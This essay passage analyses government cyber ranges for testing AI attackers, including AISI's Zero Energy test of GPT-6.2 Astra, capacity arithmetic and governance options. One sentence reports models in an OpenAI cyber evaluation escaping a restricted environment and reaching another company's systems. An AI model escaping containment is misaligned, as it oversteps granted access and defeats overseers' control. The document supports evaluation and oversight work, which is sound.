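Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence, though a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would achieve that in about one of every twenty sets of twelve runs. Times and costs, unlike success counts, can show which Astra model is better. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or a larger budget. In its April test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI found that performance kept improving up to the test's limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

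The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it, but OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it.

Several of the test's limitations made the attackers' job easier than it would be at a well-run company. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally restrict help with hacking. The range's machines had automated protection, but no human or AI was watching for intruders and responding. The designers also turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. A mistake in the network's setup gave the models more access to internal systems than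 AISI had intended.

The network may also have been harder to attack because it was small and lacked the cloud services, real users and neglected old equipment where many attackers find openings. A bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide might have improved the results.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' ability to work through a network once they have a foothold, but not for their ability to break in from outside, because the setup error gave them access that an outsider would have had to gain. AISI will test the two starting positions separately in the next version, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

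Irregular, a private tester, reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could meaningfully threaten real systems but could not break into fully hardened ones. The model scored 52 percent on evading detection, against 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the smallest improvement among the abilities Irregular tested. The two findings are compatible, since the targets differed and Zero Energy had no security team to evade, which made evasion the ability it was least able to measure.

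### Six rules from the military record

The problems of the military ranges suggest six rules for a range that many agencies and companies share. The auditors recommended that the Defense Department rank users and measure outcomes. Applying any of the six rules to AI tests is an inference beyond the sources.

A shared range should publish its order of priority before it takes its first customer, which the military ranges never did. Models awaiting release might come first, then retests of repaired safeguards, then research, which would have a fixed share of capacity reserved for it. A late test could soon have no effect on whether a model is released. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced in November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful new model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer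 could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Reserved capacity will sometimes sit idle, and an official will have to tell some users to wait. Ranking models by release date would also let a company move up the queue by announcing an early date. The range could instead rank models by how dangerous they seem in cheap puzzle tests, and use release dates only to break ties. Its staff should log every request, including withdrawn ones, so that outsiders can check any claim that the range turned no one away.

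Planners should find out what users need before they build a range. Cyber Command produced its list of needs only after the department had set the ranges' budget. For AI tests, planners should ask which result would change a decision. OpenAI's threshold mentions hardened targets, so a range of weak networks could not show whether a model had crossed it, no matter how many runs the range could host.

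Consultation delays construction, and its findings may be out of date by the time it ends. If AISI could not foresee what models would do within the year, a committee of users is unlikely to do better. But release decisions change more slowly than models. Planners can therefore ask users about these decisions, leave network design to the builders, and end the consultation after about six weeks.

Every network should go into a library as a template that other sites can load. Without a library, each site repeats much of the five months of work that AISI did. The library needs permanent staff to patch the templates, because an unpatched copy soon becomes easier to attack than the systems it imitates. Zero Energy's patches already dated from before September 2026.

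Shared templates can also leak. Developers may then train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would reflect memorization. The military has the same problem with certification scenarios, but a leaked network could spoil the test for every later model rather than for a single team. The safest compromise is to share the laborious parts, such as configured servers and simulated users, and keep the finished arrangement secret. Software may also make new networks cheaper to build. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a system called ARCeR, which builds a range from a description in ordinary language and checks that the parts are compatible. People would still have to review whether the network is realistic.

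A range for testing AI attackers needs capable defenders, because the defense is the weaker side in AI tests, unlike in military exercises, where it was usually the attackers. After its April test, AISI said it aimed to simulate networks with real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. By December, AISI had automated protection but no responders.

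If two human defenders watched each run for 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, 39 runs would take about 1,200 hours of their time, or 30 working weeks for one person. They would also make the runs harder to compare, because people get tired and improve with practice, so the last model tested would face a different defense from the first. Testers could use the same automated defender in every run and add people to a small sample to see how much difference they make. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges for testing AI attackers, gives a reason to include defenders, since the models in its tests left warning signals when they faced defenses. A defender who notices such signals might stop an attack that would succeed on a network with no defenders.

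The range's managers should also decide in advance how to judge whether the range is useful. If they only counted runs, they would learn as little as the Defense Department did from counting users and events. One better measure is how accurate the staff's predictions are. Before each test, staff would publish the result they expect and what they think it implies for attacks on real companies, and later compare both with what happened. AISI's failed forecast for Zero Energy showed that its staff had underestimated the pace of progress, which a count of completed runs would not have shown.

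This is inexpensive but somewhat embarrassing. The harder problem is that range results may never reliably predict real harm. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh, a senior technology official at the NCSC, warned that Zero Energy does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Incident reports could partly confirm or refute that prediction. Such a rough check is better than none, provided that nobody treats the range score as a probability of disaster.

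Whoever sets priorities among users should also control the money for new capacity, which the military's joint range body never did. Control of a single budget would be powerful, and an intelligence agency that held it might put its own research ahead of a water utility's tests. A single budget is also easy to cut. One order in 2025 eliminated most of DOT&E's authorized positions, and the Federation of American Scientists proposal *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes CAISI's present funding as precarious. A multi-year budget, with a board of users able to see how the money is spent, would reduce both risks but not remove them.

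### What AI tests change

Most of the military's scheduling problems don't arise when the participant is an AI model, because testing one doesn't require travel, a secure room or a place in the annual exercise calendar. If the range consists entirely of virtual machines, testers can start dozens of copies of it on the same evening, each with its own model.

Copying also changes the purpose of a scenario. People use a range to improve, so an old scenario is still useful to a new team. Testers use it to measure models, and a run normally has no lasting effect on a model unless its developer later trains on the record. Once the best models succeed every time, the success rate can no longer rank them, and builders have to supply a harder network.

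They have little time to do it. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that models with downloadable weights trail the leading ones by four to six months, and expected the downloadable models to gain abilities like Astra's during 2027. A major military exercise takes eight to twelve months to prepare, and a range event that took as long would take longer than that gap.

Skilled people are still scarce. A team that needs five months to build a network can build about two and a half a year, so a range that wanted four new networks a year would need two teams. Defenders are scarce too, for the same reason as red teams.

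Secure hosting is another bottleneck. The developer wants to protect its unreleased model, and the government wants to protect scenarios that draw on secret intelligence, so both need to trust the machines that host them. The network must also contain the model. In July 2026, OpenAI said that models in a cyber evaluation had escaped a restricted environment and reached another company's systems, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. AISI disabled internet access throughout its Zero Energy runs.

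Experts also have to review what the models did, because a count of successes would not show why a run succeeded or failed. A run may succeed because of a mistake in the range, as the setup error at AISI shows, or fail because a server crashed.

### A worked example of capacity

By a standard formula, testers need about 39 runs of each model to distinguish one that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds 80 percent of the time. This assumes they accept a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference where there is none and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the real one. Testing five models on four ranges then requires 780 runs (39 × 5 × 4). If each run lasts 12 hours, the total is 9,360 range-hours, which 28 range copies running in parallel could complete in two weeks (336 hours).

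Everything here except the formula is an assumption, including the number of models and ranges. The two weeks are a guess at what a release schedule would allow. Under President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Two weeks of runs would leave about two weeks for setup and review. The table shows how the answer changes with the other assumptions.

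| Case | Runs | Range-hours | Copies needed for two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 against 80 percent, 12 hours a run | 780 | 9,360 | 28 |
| Same, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours | 780 | about 12,000 | 36 |
| Same, at GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours | 780 | about 33,200 | 99 |
| 10 against 90 percent, 12 hours a run | 140 | 1,680 | 5 |

The last row assumes about seven runs per model on each range, which is enough when the difference is that large. Deciding which differences matter therefore affects the bill more than any improvement in the machines. The assumed 12 hours is a little short for the newest model and much too short for the one before it.

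Real tests have used fewer runs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of two older ranges, and the model solved one six times and the other three times. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 26 to 88 percent. *AgentCyberRange* also found large differences between runs of the same system, which is another reason to do more runs.

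More runs also allow more comparisons, some of which will show differences by chance. Five models form ten pairs, so comparing every pair on four ranges takes 40 comparisons. If all the models were equal, a 5 percent error rate would still produce about two false differences. Testers should specify the few comparisons that matter before they start.

Reviewing the runs would be harder than running them, so a range that doubled its servers without adding reviewers would only accumulate more unread records. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, model use for all 780 runs would total about $131,000. If an expert then spent four hours on the record of each run, the review would take 3,120 hours, or 39 people working for two weeks. Reviewing one run in ten would take four people. The four hours are also an assumption, but even at one hour a run, a full review would occupy ten people for the two weeks.

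### One range, linked ranges or rented ones

A single national range would make the six rules easiest to follow, because one organization would rank the users, keep the library and hold the budget. It would also keep secret scenarios and their reviewers within one security perimeter. Several American proposals would move toward a central body. FAS wants a national center because, in its view, CAISI lacks the resources and powers to evaluate the most advanced models independently. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory at the Commerce Department, whose responsibilities already include developing evaluation methods. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

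A single range has no independent check on its results. If AISI's setup error had gone unnoticed at the country's only range, every result would have had the same flaw. With a single queue, one security incident can also stop all testing, much as the Orlando range paused in 2016, partly to renew its security approval.

Linked ranges allow a second assessment and let specialists stay near their equipment. The Department of Energy's Mjölnir AI Testbed is a shared facility of this kind, open to utilities, equipment vendors, researchers and others. It measures how well AI models in energy systems withstand attack, so it is a precedent for a shared sector facility but not for testing AI attackers. Ranges can also be linked across borders. Britain is opening AISI's expertise to other countries, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. *In Which Areas of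 Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that states working together may need to build and maintain shared computing resources, but warns that this could reveal sensitive details of their national facilities.

Separate calendars and a security agreement for every connection hampered the military's linked ranges. AI ranges can avoid much of this by sending each other templates instead of connecting their networks. Two sites could then run the same test independently and compare results. However, every additional site is another place from which a template can leak.

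Renting computers suits the uneven workload. If the range ran six campaigns a year like the one above, its 28 copies would be in use for 12 weeks and idle for 40. The range could rent commercial computers only when testers needed them. Private companies such as SpecterOps and Irregular already have some of the skills.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the NSA bill with a colleague, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. His point about clearances is the stronger one, since a government can buy capacity faster than it can clear people. Renting also creates conflicts of interest. Google and Microsoft both sell cloud computing and develop AI models, so a government that rented from either might test a company's unreleased model on a competitor's machines. A private tester that gets most of its income from AI developers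 also has a reason to avoid offending them.

The worked example supports combining the three. Machines are cheap and idle for most of the year, but builders, defenders and reviewers are always scarce. A government would do best to employ those people permanently in one body, give it the library and the budget, and rent machines for unclassified tests. It would need its own secure machines for secret scenarios and for models that developers will not let out of a trusted facility. A second site, at a university or an allied institute, could repeat a sample of the tests from the same templates. The case for a larger national facility would be stronger if most scenarios had to be secret or depended on physical equipment that no one can copy quickly, such as power-station controllers.
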